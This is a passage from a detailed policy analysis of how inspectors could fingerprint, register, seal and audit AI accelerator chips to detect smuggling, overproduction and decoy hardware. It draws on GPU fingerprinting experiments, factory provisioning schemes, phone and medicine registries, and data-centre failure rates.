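1. The server sends a seed that it hasn't used before with that GPU.
2. In each of the GPU's processing blocks, the seed selects one thread (a single stream of instructions) and a short delay.
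3. After the delay, each selected thread adds one to a counter that all the blocks share, and records the number it found there. The numbers show the order in which the threads arrived.
4. The GPU repeats this for many rounds with new threads and delays, and regularly brings all the blocks back into step.
5. The recorded numbers together form the fingerprint, which the server compares with the ones on file.

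The experiment used 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud marketplace. The test ran ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the enrollment and the other two as later checks. The distance between two fingerprints was the sum of the differences between their numbers, and the closest enrolled fingerprint counted as the match.

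Tee and Happel identified the right GPU from a single run 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5 per cent). Occasionally, a GPU gave a reading far from its usual ones. When they took two runs and used whichever matched better, accuracy rose to 100 per cent (interval 98.5 to 100 per cent). They also ran 16 seeds on eight GPUs and found that different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

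This is an impressive result for software that runs on unmodified GPUs and compares the readings without machine learning. Happel works for TamperSec, a hardware security company, and so has a commercial interest in the field. The two have published their code and data, so others can repeat the test.

### What 24 GPUs can't establish

Twenty-four GPUs form only 276 pairs, while a registry of 100,000 chips contains about 5 billion. Even if all 276 pairs were independent and none looked alike, the true rate of lookalikes could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, each chip in the registry could pass for around 1,000 others. The real rate may be far lower, but the experiment is too small to show that. The confidence interval describes further readings of these 24 GPUs, not readings of other chips, so it can't show that either.

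Tee and Happel had enrolled every GPU in the test, and the computer always chose the closest match. An inspector also has to be able to reject a GPU that was never enrolled. This requires a threshold for how close a match must be, and occasional stray readings make it hard to set one that catches decoys without rejecting genuine GPUs.

The experiment also doesn't show that a fingerprint lasts. Tee and Happel say fingerprints still need testing across temperatures, after transport and power cuts, and over a GPU's working life. They report no test like DrawnApart's processor swap, which would show whether an H200 keeps its fingerprint in a different server.

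Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, timed how long each core of a GPU takes to fetch data from a shared memory cache. The time depends on where the core sits on the chip and ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles. Two L40 GPUs had almost the same average time, but their maps of fast and slow cores differed enough for a program to tell the GPUs apart every time. An hour at full load left each core's average time almost unchanged, which is some evidence that this kind of fingerprint is stable.

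The finer detail did shift when the GPU was busy. The accuracy of a program trained to recognise individual cores on an idle L40 was only 8.5 per cent under load, but recovered to 91.4 per cent after retraining under load. An inspector might therefore need to enrol and check a GPU under matching conditions.

Alpay and Başaran suspect that disabled cores account for part of the difference between their two GPUs, since each L40 has only 142 of its 144 cores enabled. There are at most 10,296 possible combinations of two disabled cores, so among 100,000 chips, about ten would share each pattern on average. The remaining manufacturing variation would have to distinguish chips with the same pattern. Alpay and Başaran acknowledge that two L40s can't represent a whole population.

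The hardest question is whether an attacker could calculate the right fingerprint without the GPU. Tee and Happel acknowledge that their method fails if someone can simulate the chip quickly enough, but they don't test whether this is possible. The arbiter PUF is a discouraging precedent, because its answers also come from a race and also looked random. A GPU's owner can run as many seeds as it likes to train a model that predicts the fingerprints. An owner who finds a faster way to run the test could also use the time saved to hide that the GPU has been moved, because the server estimates distance from how soon the answer arrives.

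Tee and Happel suggest developing many different tests, so that an attacker who had beaten the known ones would still fear a new one. That would help, but a test invented after the chips are sold would have no enrolled readings to compare against unless inspectors brought the chips in again. Enrollment for five years of weekly checks would require 260 seeds and, at eight runs per seed, would occupy each GPU for about an hour and 40 minutes.

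For now, it makes more sense to add a fingerprint to the identity key than to replace the key with one. With both in place, an attacker would have to extract the key and imitate the fingerprint.

### Enclosures that hold the key

A PUF can also be the wrapping around a chip. Older security enclosures contain a mesh of fine conductors and monitor its electrical resistance, which takes continuous power. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a newer type that can work without it. The mesh's capacitance, its ability to hold electric charge, varies slightly from one enclosure to the next. When the device starts, it measures the mesh, derives a key from the result and uses that key to decrypt its other secrets. If somebody has damaged the mesh, the measurements change and the device can't recover the key. Cutting the power first doesn't help the attacker,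 because the enclosure has no alarm that needs to stay on.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes this as one way to protect AI accelerators. After tampering, the device could no longer sign attestations, so an inspector could use a valid signature to check that the wrapping was intact as well as to identify the device. This would suit the enclosure Scher and Thiergart suggest for keeping an existing GPU and its security processor together.

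The device must tolerate ordinary changes in its surroundings but react to an attack, which is difficult to achieve. Error correction that recovers the key on a hot day may also recover it after somebody has made a very small hole in the enclosure. If the designer allows less correction, a change in temperature may prevent an honest owner from recovering the key. AI accelerators are difficult to protect this way because their temperature changes with their workload, and the enclosure has to let heat out and power and data cables in.

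Repairs would also be difficult, because a technician who opened the enclosure to replace a failed part would destroy the key, and an inspector would have to attend while the owner fitted and enrolled a new enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that tamper-evident enclosures may be enough where inspectors can visit and don't need to stop misuse immediately, and points out that data centres typically have cameras already.

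## Enrolling chips at manufacture and keeping the registry honest

Every later check of a chip relies on its enrollment record, so any mistake in that record carries over to those checks. Inspectors will not look for a chip that was never entered in the registry.

Enrolling chips at the factory reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Several companies handle an AI accelerator before its first owner does, and any of them could falsify the record.

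### From wafer to server

A foundry makes dozens of chips at a time on a silicon disc called a wafer. It tests each chip, then cuts the wafer into separate chips, called dies. A packaging company joins each good die to its memory and tests the result. Other companies solder the packages to boards, build the boards into servers and sell them.

| Stage | What can identify the chip | Who has it | What a dishonest party could do |
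|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | A number in its fuses | The foundry | Run extra wafers, or report good dies as failures |
| Packaging and final test | An identity key with a certificate, and a printed serial number | The packaging company | Copy keys, or report good chips as damaged |
| Board assembly | The board's serial number or fingerprint | A contract manufacturer | Record a processor on the wrong board |
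| Server integration | A list of the GPUs in each server | The server maker | List GPUs that went elsewhere |
| Sale | The owner's name and address | Sellers and distributors | Name a front company as the owner |

*Identities and Root Keys*, a document from the open-source security chip project OpenTitan, describes a 256-bit identifier that is written into each die's fuses, for instance at wafer test. It can include the wafer's lot number and the die's position on the wafer. Like a serial number, the identifier doesn't prove that a chip is genuine, but every die has one before the wafer is cut, so a missing die leaves a gap in the record.

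The chip receives its secrets later, usually at the final test. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* assumes that neither the foundry nor the packaging company can keep them confidential. It relies instead on a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device on the factory floor that signs with its keys but doesn't release them. Chips can travel between factories locked, and the tester needs a code to unlock them.

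The scheme also assumes that the foundry and the packaging company don't conspire. That assumption is shaky for AI accelerators because, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, virtually all high-end accelerators use a packaging process from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that also makes most of the advanced wafers. An inspectorate that can watch only one stage should probably choose the final test and have its own HSM countersign each certificate.

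### Putting a key into a chip

The factory can generate a chip's secrets and inject them, or the chip can generate its own. Injection is riskier, because someone could record the secrets during the process and the registry would show nothing wrong. Nvidia destroys its copies of the H100's private keys, but an inspectorate cannot confirm this afterwards.

OpenTitan's procedure for keys generated on the chip avoids this problem:

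1. The tester unlocks the chip and loads signed software.
2. The chip generates its secrets from its own source of randomness and stores them.
3. The chip exports its public key with an authentication code, which it calculates from a secret it shares with the factory's signing equipment.
4. The equipment checks the code and signs a certificate for the public key.
5. The chip stores the certificate, and the equipment sends a copy to the registry.

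Without the authentication code, a dishonest worker could submit a public key from a laptop and receive a genuine certificate for it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a similar check and places the signing on an isolated factory network.

Generating keys on the chip is safer only if the chip's source of randomness is sound. A rigged design could produce keys that look random but that its designer can predict. Comparing entries in the registry won't reveal this, so outside experts would need to examine the design.

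A stolen signing key would do more damage than a stolen device key. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, carried valid software signatures that its makers apparently produced with keys stolen from two Taiwanese chip companies. An HSM makes a key hard to steal, but somebody who controls the HSM can still misuse the key. The manufacturer can set the HSM to stop after an agreed number of signatures, and give each factory its own signing key so that revoking one doesn't affect chips from the others. Caliptra's fuses have room for an HSM identifier, which could help trace the affected chips.

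The registry can limit the damage further by listing the public key of every enrolled chip, because a forged certificate's public key won't be on the list even if its signature is valid. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* allows a chip to sign its own certificate if the verifier can check the public key against a trustworthy registry. Under a treaty, this would avoid relying on an American company's signing key. But anyone who can add entries to the registry could then create chips that look genuine.

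### Two chips with one identity

Duplicate identities rarely arise by chance. If a manufacturer gave ten million chips random 64-bit numbers, the probability that any two would match is about 1 in 370,000. A duplicate therefore almost always points to fraud or a faulty procedure, such as a test machine that writes the same default value into a whole batch.

The registry's software can compare each new number and public key with every existing one, which is much easier than comparing noisy fingerprints. When it finds a match, it should keep both entries and mark them as disputed, because the earlier one may belong to a decoy that a cheat enrolled before the real chip reached the end of the production line.

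### Chips made beyond the order

An overproduced chip may never enter the registry. To find out whether any are missing, inspectors can start from the number of wafers and calculate how many chips there should be:

good dies = wafers × sites per wafer × yield

The yield is the share of sites that pass the test. Suppose a foundry processes 1,000 wafers with 60 sites each and reports a yield of 70 per cent. That makes 60,000 × 0.70 = 42,000 good dies, so a registry with 42,000 entries appears complete. But if the true yield was 72 per cent, the foundry made 43,200 good dies, and understating the yield by two percentage points has hidden 1,200 of them, enough for 150 eight-GPU servers if each GPU uses one die.

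The same understatement across the industry would hide far more dies. Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC shipped about 3.4 million advanced wafers in 2025 and that the four main designers of AI accelerators used about a tenth of them. At 60 sites per wafer, a two-point gap on those accelerator wafers would hide roughly 400,000 dies in one year, close to Tavenner's figure for two years of smuggling into China. The comparison is rough because sites per wafer vary and some accelerators use more than one die.

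Outsiders couldn't detect such a gap from public information, because the 1,200 hidden dies amount to less than 3 per cent of the reported output and outside estimates are less precise than that. Epoch AI has to estimate yields, which typically range from 50 to 85 per cent at this level of technology, because neither TSMC nor the designers disclose them. Even its count of TSMC's most advanced wafers in 2025 was between 4 and 13 per cent higher than another analyst's, depending on the quarter.

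Customers may not know the true yield either. TechPowerUp's *Samsung Employees Being Investigated for "Fabricating" Yields* (2022) reports allegations that staff falsified yield figures for Samsung's advanced chips so that production could go ahead. They apparently overstated the yield, whereas a foundry hiding chips would understate it.

Inspectors with access to the factory can ask for the rejected dies instead of accepting a percentage. In the example, the foundry claims 18,000 failures, but 1,200 of those dies work, or one in 15. If inspectors retest 45 rejects chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one working die is 1 − (14/15)<sup>45</sup>, or about 95 per cent. One die that passes isn't proof of fraud, since it may have narrowly failed the first time or be suitable for a cheaper product. The foundry could also sell the 1,200 working dies and replace them with dead ones from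 undeclared wafers. Inspectors therefore need to count every wafer that enters the line and match each reject to its recorded position.

Chips can also be hidden at the packaging stage. Epoch AI gives a yield of 95 to 99 per cent for the older of TSMC's two main packaging processes, so the 42,000 good dies could become anything from 39,900 to 41,580 finished chips. That four-point range is wider than the two-point gap at the foundry.

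But the later stages are also easier to monitor. AI accelerators use only a tenth of TSMC's advanced wafers, so extra wafers could go unnoticed among those for phones. In 2025, the same four designers used about 87 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity and 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, by value. An H200 needs 141 gigabytes of that memory, which comes from other companies. A foundry that hid good dies would also have to obtain memory for them without the purchases showing up in its suppliers' sales records.

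The comparison has to follow individual batches because chips are sold some time after their wafers are finished. Epoch AI assumes a gap of about ten weeks, but some chips wait much longer. It cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. A registry that recorded chips only at sale would have missed all of them.

The cost of making a chip won't deter anyone from hiding it. Epoch AI estimates that the materials and manufacturing for an H200 cost $3,480, a small fraction of its price.

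### Locking chips until the designer releases them

A certificate lets inspectors recognise an unrecorded chip but doesn't stop the chip from working. *EPIC* (Roy, Koushanfar and Markov, 2008) proposes a way to stop it. The designer adds logic gates to the circuit, and the chip gives wrong results unless those gates receive the right key. Each chip creates its own key pair when it first starts. The factory sends the public key to the designer, who returns an unlocking code that works only on that chip. The designer can therefore count the activated chips, whatever yield the factory reports.

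Researchers have since broken many locks of this kind. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) describes how an attack that searches for inputs that expose wrong keys defeated the early schemes. Designers then changed the locks so that each step of the attack could rule out only one wrong key, but other researchers found weaknesses in the structure of those circuits. A foundry has the whole design, so it is well placed to try such attacks.

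A lock would still hinder a small group of dishonest factory workers, who would have to break it and might also need to alter the chip. It does not protect against a dishonest designer, who can issue extra codes. Under a treaty, a neutral body would have to approve each code, and governments may not want to let a foreign organisation control whether their chips start.

### False scrap and repair entries

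An owner can hide an enrolled chip by reporting that it has failed. Avellar and Grunewald's figure of 0.45 per cent of GPUs replaced each year would mean about 450 a year in a registry of 100,000. An owner who reported 900 could plausibly blame a bad batch or a hot building, and keep 450 working chips out of the registry.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), on verifying rules for AI training, proposes that officials investigate when an owner loses or destroys a large number of chips. This is too lenient towards an owner who loses a few at a time. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is stricter. It would count broken and surplus chips as working until the treaty organisation has arranged for their destruction to be certified, and it would bar governments from destroying any without oversight.

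Caliptra has a "scrap" state that erases the chip's secrets and can't be reversed. An erased chip can no longer identify itself, so an inspector should challenge it first, then watch the owner put it in the scrap state and physically destroy it. If the erasure comes first, the owner can present any dead chip as the registered one. A chip that is too damaged to answer has to be identified another way, such as by its fingerprint.

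Repairs need a time limit, or an owner could hide a chip indefinitely by listing it as "away for repair". The repairer should confirm each chip's arrival and departure independently of the owner. Caliptra has a state for returned chips that reopens internal test access and marks the end of the chip's working life, so something is wrong if the registry lists such a chip as back in service.

### What the registry should hold

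A useful entry would include:

- the chip's model, serial number, public key and any fingerprint
- its wafer lot and position, the factory that enrolled it and the HSM that signed its certificate
- its current owner, location, board and server
- every sale, move, repair and inspection, with the names of those who reported them
- its status, such as working, under repair, disputed or destroyed

The registry should not hold private keys. Any secret lists of challenges and responses should be in a separate system, because many people will need to read the registry's ordinary entries.

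No single party should be able to change a chip's recorded owner or declare the chip destroyed. The seller and the buyer should both sign a sale, and an inspector should countersign any report that a chip was destroyed. Staff who correct a mistake should add a new entry and leave the old one visible. Published hashes of the registry would expose secret edits, but they can't show that an entry was true when it was made.

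Two signatures are little help when the customer is a shell company. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites a think-tank report in which government officials said that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's shell companies. A registry could have recorded every die correctly and still listed the wrong owner. Those shell companies received more than a thousand times as many dies as were hidden in the yield example, so checking customers' identities deserves at least as much effort as counting wafers.

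### Shavit's directory and later proposals

Shavit proposes a directory of who owns each chip used to train AI models, so that inspectors can choose chips at random. Tracking would start with monitoring at the foundries, perhaps by continuous video. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make efficient training chips, and Shavit expects that countries could detect new ones by following sales of chipmaking equipment. Each company that handles the wafers or dies would be responsible for any that go missing in its possession. When a chip reaches its final owner, the directory would link its unique number to that owner, who would have to report later sales and damage.

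Random inspections test the registry as well as the chips. They can reveal that a listed chip is missing, but inspectors can't sample a chip that was never listed. To catch unlisted chips, Shavit relies on the factory counts and on discovering undeclared data centres. Individual buyers could be exempt as long as they account for only a small share of sales. A smuggler could abuse that exemption by buying through many individuals, so the registry should still record the first sale.

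Later proposals would extend the reporting requirements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have producers, sellers and resellers report transfers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add the chip's declared use to these reports and calls for certified outside auditors, warning that without credible checks such a system could become "symbolic rather than operational". The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice before a chip moves, which would give inspectors time to challenge the move.

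These proposals say much less about how a registry should handle bad data, which has been a serious problem for working registries.

### Phones in Bangladesh and medicines in Europe

Every mobile phone is supposed to have a unique number called an IMEI, which networks can use to block stolen or illegally imported phones. The phone reports this number without a signature to prove it, and people can reprogram many phones to report a different one.

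Bangladesh launched a national IMEI register on 1 January 2026. *Millions of 'cloned handsets' to remain active in Bangladesh despite NEIR rollout* (2026) gives figures the government released two days later. One IMEI, a string of fourteen nines, had appeared on about 39.1 million devices over ten years. Another had appeared on 1.95 million devices, and a single zero had appeared on 586,331.

The largest figure probably overstates the number of devices. TBS Graduates' *We assumed widespread use of cloned, fake phones* explains that the figure counts combinations of identity document, phone number and IMEI, so one phone that changed hands could count more than once. Some of the devices may also have been security cameras and similar equipment. But a zero is not a valid IMEI, and a format check at enrollment would have rejected it.

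The government marked the phones "grey" instead of disconnecting them, because disconnection would have punished millions of people who might not have known their phones were fake. The operators of a chip registry could face the same choice if they discovered a bad batch after thousands of honest companies had bought from it. They can avoid most such cases by rejecting duplicates from the first day, when few owners would be affected.

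The register also contained accidental false entries. Phone companies uploaded more than three billion records, including old ones, and the system showed the date of the transfer as the current date. Many people then found far too many phones registered in their names. A chip registry would have the same problem with the millions of accelerators already in use. It should store the date of each event separately from the date when somebody entered it, and mark chips enrolled after sale as having weaker evidence.

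Medicines are a better model in some ways. Since February 2019, European Union rules have required most packs of prescription medicine to carry a unique code and a seal or similar device that shows tampering. The manufacturer uploads the code to a shared database, and the pharmacist scans the pack and marks the code as used. If a counterfeiter copies a code, the second pack to reach a pharmacy triggers an alert. The second pack may be the genuine one, so the alert shows that a duplicate exists but not which pack is fake.

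In the system's early months, false alerts were common because some manufacturers had not uploaded their codes and some pharmacies had misconfigured their scanners. Staff who see many false alerts learn to ignore them, so a chip registry should have a trial period before anyone faces penalties.

The code on a pack of pills is deactivated after one final check, but an accelerator works for years and may change owners several times, so its registry entry has to stay accurate throughout. However, a chip with an identity key can sign a fresh challenge, which neither a phone's IMEI nor a printed code can do.

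### Who should run it

The manufacturer is the obvious candidate to run the registry because it already has the production records and certificates, knows its first customers and could start soonest. But it profits from sales that an honest registry might block, and the charges against Super Micro's co-founder show why a regulator shouldn't rely on a seller alone.

A manufacturer may also not be candid about what is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's trade association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

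A government can demand records from every manufacturer and prosecute people who falsify them. The Chip Security Act would move the United States in this direction. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several security measures, including periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. A government registry that manufacturers must supply with data seems the best choice for enforcing one country's export rules.

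Other countries would have good reason to distrust a registry run by one government under a treaty. That government could leave out its own chips, or use its rivals' entries to learn where their largest data centres are. Shavit therefore proposes an international consortium, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a body would be more neutral, but governments would have to negotiate its powers and budget, and it would still depend on manufacturers for the first record of each chip.

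In Europe's medicine system, non-profit organisations set up by the industry run the databases, and national regulators supervise them. For chips, manufacturers could enrol each one while inspectors from an international body watch, national agencies could record sales, and the international body could keep its own copy of the registry and investigate any differences. Keeping several copies makes it harder to edit the registry secretly but makes a leak more likely. Governments that object to sharing exact locations could give the international body a hash computed from each address and a secret random number, which stops anyone from guessing the address. They could then reveal the address only when inspectors select that site.

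## Recording which chip belongs under which seal

A registry can list a chip under the right server, and an inspector can find an unbroken seal on that server, even though the chip is somewhere else. Neither the seal nor a signed response from the chip proves that the chip is in that server.

An inspector seals the lid of a server containing eight accelerators, A to H, each with its own identity key, and comes back six months later. If the owner has replaced the server with another of the same model and moved the genuine seal across without leaving a trace, the inspector finds an intact seal on the wrong server. Or the owner may have removed H and installed it in another building. If the inspector sends challenges over the data centre's network, all eight chips respond correctly, but H responds from the other building.

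To close this gap, the inspector needs a single record that shows which chips, boards, server, enclosure and seal belong together. Someone the inspectorate trusts has to watch the record being made.

### Making the record

For the example server, the procedure could go like this:

1. Staff open the server. The inspector counts eight accelerator boards and notes the serial number and position of each.
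2. Staff close the lid. The inspector fits the seal, then takes an image of it and of a feature of the case that is hard to copy, such as a weld.
3. Staff start the server with only the inspector's computer connected to it. The inspector challenges the eight accelerators and the server's own security chip, and records all nine public keys.
4. The inspector looks up A to H in the registry. Each should belong to this owner and appear in no other server's current record.
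5. The inspector and the owner both sign the record.

The inspector should fit the seal before challenging the chips. Otherwise, someone could change a board after the challenge and before the lid closes.

The table shows how the checks would respond to four kinds of cheating and one honest repair.

| What happens | Seal | Challenge to the chips | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner swaps the whole server for a duplicate | Fails, if the seal is hard to copy | Fails, because A to H don't answer | The list of keys to expect |
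| The owner moves the genuine seal to another server without leaving a trace | Passes | Eight valid answers from the wrong chips | The keys and the case don't match this seal |
| The owner changes chips before sealing | Passes | Passes at every later visit | Nothing later, but the keys don't match the registry on the day of sealing |
| The owner removes H after sealing | Should show the opening | Seven answers, or a strange chip in H's place | It identifies H as the missing chip |
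| Staff replace a failed chip, C | Shows the opening | A new chip answers in C's place | A repair entry explains both changes |

The moved seal shows why the inspector needs a record of which chip belongs under which seal. An inspector who didn't know which eight chips to expect would accept any eight genuine ones with valid certificates.

Relying on the keys alone and leaving the server unsealed may be enough against smugglers, but a government might be able to extract a key. With a joint record of chips and seals, the government would also have to defeat the seal on that particular server.

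### The Python seal and designing for a seal

Sandia's engineers faced a smaller version of this problem within a single seal. In *Python Fiber-Optic Seal*, Tolk, Insch and colleagues describe a loop of fibre-optic cable whose ends meet in a seal body. Installing the seal creates a unique pattern in the fibres, which identifies that closure. The body has its own fingerprint, a patch of reflective particles, so an attacker can't replace it with another body of the same make. One reader records both patterns, and a program compares them with the earlier images.

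*Hydra Tamper Indicating Seal* (2023), from the Savannah River National Laboratory, describes a newer seal that combines the two. A clear cube holds the ends of the wire. The inspector pushes in a plunger, which spreads adhesive full of reflective particles through the gap around it. A reader then hardens the adhesive and takes eight photographs, two of each face under different lighting. The particle pattern doesn't exist until the seal closes, so a forger can't prepare a copy in advance. Inspectors can also check the seal in place, which matters in a data centre because removing a seal for laboratory examination would mean making a new record each time.

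Neither seal identifies what is inside the box. A seal can do that only if the box and its contents suit it. Tolk advises engineers to include the tag and the equipment for checking it while designing the item, and warns that tagging can't simply be applied off the shelf.

An ordinary server's lid may lift off, but trays may also slide out of the front and fans out of the back, so a seal on the lid may guard only one of several ways in. A designer who planned for sealing would run the seal's wire across every route through which someone could remove an accelerator. The designer would also put the seal where it could be read without pulling the server from its rack, and keep the parts that technicians replace most often outside the sealed space.

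### Certificates for whole computers

Computer manufacturers already produce a digital version of much of this record. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) defines a platform certificate, a signed statement that a particular computer contains a particular trusted platform module (TPM). The certificate must give the computer's manufacturer, model and version. It can also list the serial numbers of the computer and its components, and refer to separate certificates for those components. The example server's certificate could refer to one certificate for each of A to H.

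The component list is optional, and the 2020 standard classes it as "not security related". This suits an inspectorate poorly, because it cares most about the components. The current version, which the Trusted Computing Group published in January 2026, also covers computers whose identity comes from DICE instead of a TPM. An inspectorate would still have to add the images of the seal and the case.

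*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried these certificates on laptops and servers from several manufacturers. Dell's software, for example, checks the signature on a server's certificate and challenges the server to prove that it holds the matching key. It then lists the components it finds and marks any missing or different component as a mismatch.

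In one test, the team gave Intel's software the component record of a different machine, and the check correctly failed. Monitoring software also detected a component swap that the team simulated on a virtual machine. These tests show that the software notices an undisguised swap, but they provide little evidence about whether it would notice a disguised one, because the team did not have anyone attack the system.

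A disguised swap could well succeed, because much of the comparison relies on manufacturers, models and serial numbers, which a decoy component can copy. Three Seagate hard drives in the prototype were better protected because each signed a challenge with its own key, as an accelerator can. But the challenge that proved a drive's identity was a timestamp, so someone who knew roughly when the check would happen could have the genuine drive sign the likely times in advance. An inspector should use random numbers instead.

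The standard also provides for repairs. If staff replace C with a new accelerator, J, somebody issues a "delta" certificate that lists only the change and refers to the previous certificate. After several repairs, the chain of certificates gives the server's full history. A delta certificate can't cover a replacement TPM, because the TPM ties the chain to the machine. An inspectorate could adopt the same rule and start a new record whenever staff replace the server's own security chip.

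According to Diamond and colleagues, the computer's owner generally issues the delta certificate. That is sensible for a company worried about its suppliers, but an inspectorate that accepted such certificates would be letting the owner approve its own swaps. Dell's procedure is closer to what an inspectorate needs, because the manufacturer's technicians record the new components and Dell signs the list again. Under a treaty, an inspector should sign it as well.

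### Rules for breaking a seal

An honest repair and a theft both leave a broken seal and a missing chip, so the parties have to agree beforehand on what makes a repair legitimate.

The safest rule would allow technicians to break a seal only in front of an inspector. This is practical at a large site with resident inspectors. At a small or remote site, named technicians could report the fault and then do the work in front of a camera that the inspectorate controls. Anyone should be able to break a seal in an emergency, such as a fire or a coolant leak, as long as the owner reports it within hours and leaves the server alone afterwards.

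Replacing C could then work as follows:

1. The owner reports the fault, and the registry lists C as under repair. If C can still answer a challenge, the inspectorate sends one before anybody touches the server.
2. A technician cuts the seal and keeps the pieces, then removes C and puts it in a container with a seal of its own.
3. The technician fits J, a spare that the owner has already enrolled.
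4. The inspector repeats the sealing procedure, in person or by camera, and creates a new record for A, B, J and D to H. The old record stays in the registry.
5. C continues to count towards the owner's total until an inspector has identified it and watched its destruction. The registry then retires its identity permanently.

If a repairer returns C in working order, the owner can use it as a spare under the same identity. But if a response to a challenge ever uses a retired key, somebody has kept the chip or extracted its key, and the inspectorate should investigate immediately.

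### How long a mismatch may stand

The time limit should depend on whether a chip has failed to answer or has given the wrong answer.

Chips often stop responding even when nobody has tampered with them. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, an American supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. In one case, an error in a GPU's control processor stopped the GPU from working, and staff had to let other jobs finish before they could restart the server. Recovery took 23 hours, although nobody had to replace any hardware. An inspectorate that raised an alarm after an hour without a response would often accuse honest owners. Three days would be a reasonable starting point, because by then the owner should have restored the chip or reported a fault.

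If a different chip answers in H's place, somebody has changed the hardware, because a fault doesn't give one chip another chip's key. Unless a repair entry records the change, the owner should leave the server untouched until an inspector arrives. The owner should do the same on finding a broken seal that nobody has reported.

Reported repairs can take much longer. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a training system with about 2,000 accelerators, attributes most of the system's server repair time to the schedules of outside servicing companies, so a failed chip may wait for weeks. This does little harm if the chip is in a sealed container and still counts towards the owner's total.

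The agreement should also cap the number of unexplained mismatches at any one time. Otherwise, an owner with 100,000 chips could keep 1,000 of them silent for three days, bring them back and silence another 1,000. No chip would exceed the time limit, but the owner would always have 1,000 chips running unseen by the inspectorate.

### What sealing would cost a data centre

Large data centres have hardware faults every day. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78 per cent of the interruptions. At that rate, a site with 1,000 servers would have about 650 hardware interruptions a year. Rates differ between Meta's clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) gives 2.34 failures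 per 1,000 server-days for one and 6.50 for another.

Many of these failures wouldn't require anyone to break a seal. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, in which it resolved 73 per cent. Some of the remaining failures would need only a reset.

Hardware failure rates better indicate how often technicians would need to open a server. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and that many of the failures needed vendor repair. If those percentages refer to servers, a site with 1,000 servers would have between 240 and 600 failures a year. At the annual replacement rate of 0.45 per cent that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the site would replace only about 36 of its 8,000 accelerators a year.

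At a site of this size, one or two resident inspectors could attend even 600 openings a year, or about 12 a week. If every repair had to wait a day for an inspector, the site would lose 600 server-days out of 365,000, or 0.16 per cent of its capacity. For comparison, Delta's GPU servers were already unavailable about 0.5 per cent of the time. But a site with 100,000 accelerators could have 20 openings a day, and its owner would probably insist on inspectors working in shifts.

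A smaller sealed area would reduce the burden. The study of Meta's clusters traced the faults in about 40 servers that kept failing. GPUs caused 28 per cent and the connections between components another 15 per cent. Most of the rest involved ordinary memory, network cards and power supplies. If the seals had enclosed only the GPUs and their connections, technicians could have repaired more than half of these servers without breaking a seal. The sample is small, and servers that fail repeatedly may not be typical.

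Some accelerator faults would still require replacing the whole chip. Accelerator memory caused 23 per cent of the interruptions in Salpekar and colleagues' data, more than any other cause. This memory is in the same package as the processor, so if it fails beyond recovery, the owner has to replace both and the inspectorate has to retire the chip's identity.

How much hardware each seal covers matters more in newer systems. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* predicted that machines such as Nvidia's GB200 would change the unit of repair from a server to a rack. If one seal covered the whole rack, a single repair would give a technician access to every accelerator in it. Sealing each tray separately would limit that access, but inspectors would have more seals to check.

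Sealing is easiest for servers in storage, where nothing is running and few parts need repair. Seals are also most useful there, because the chips can't answer challenges while the power is off. In the Super Micro case, inspectors could have switched on each boxed server once, recorded its chips and sealed it. At the next visit, they could have checked every seal and switched on only a few servers.

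## Inspecting chips on site for decoys

Suppose a registry lists 1,000 servers at one site, each with eight GPUs. The owner has secretly sent 50 of the servers abroad and put decoys in their racks. An inspector could look for the decoys in this order:

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Arrive at short notice | Swaps that the owner needs time to reverse or disguise | Decoys that are already good enough |
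| 2. Count the servers against the registry | Missing and extra servers | Every decoy, because it looks like a server |
| 3. Choose a random sample | Attempts to steer the inspector towards genuine servers | A few decoys among many genuine servers |
| 4. Examine the seals and tags | Opened servers and poor copies | A flawless copy or transfer |
| 5. Switch the servers on | Dead replicas | Decoys with any working electronics |
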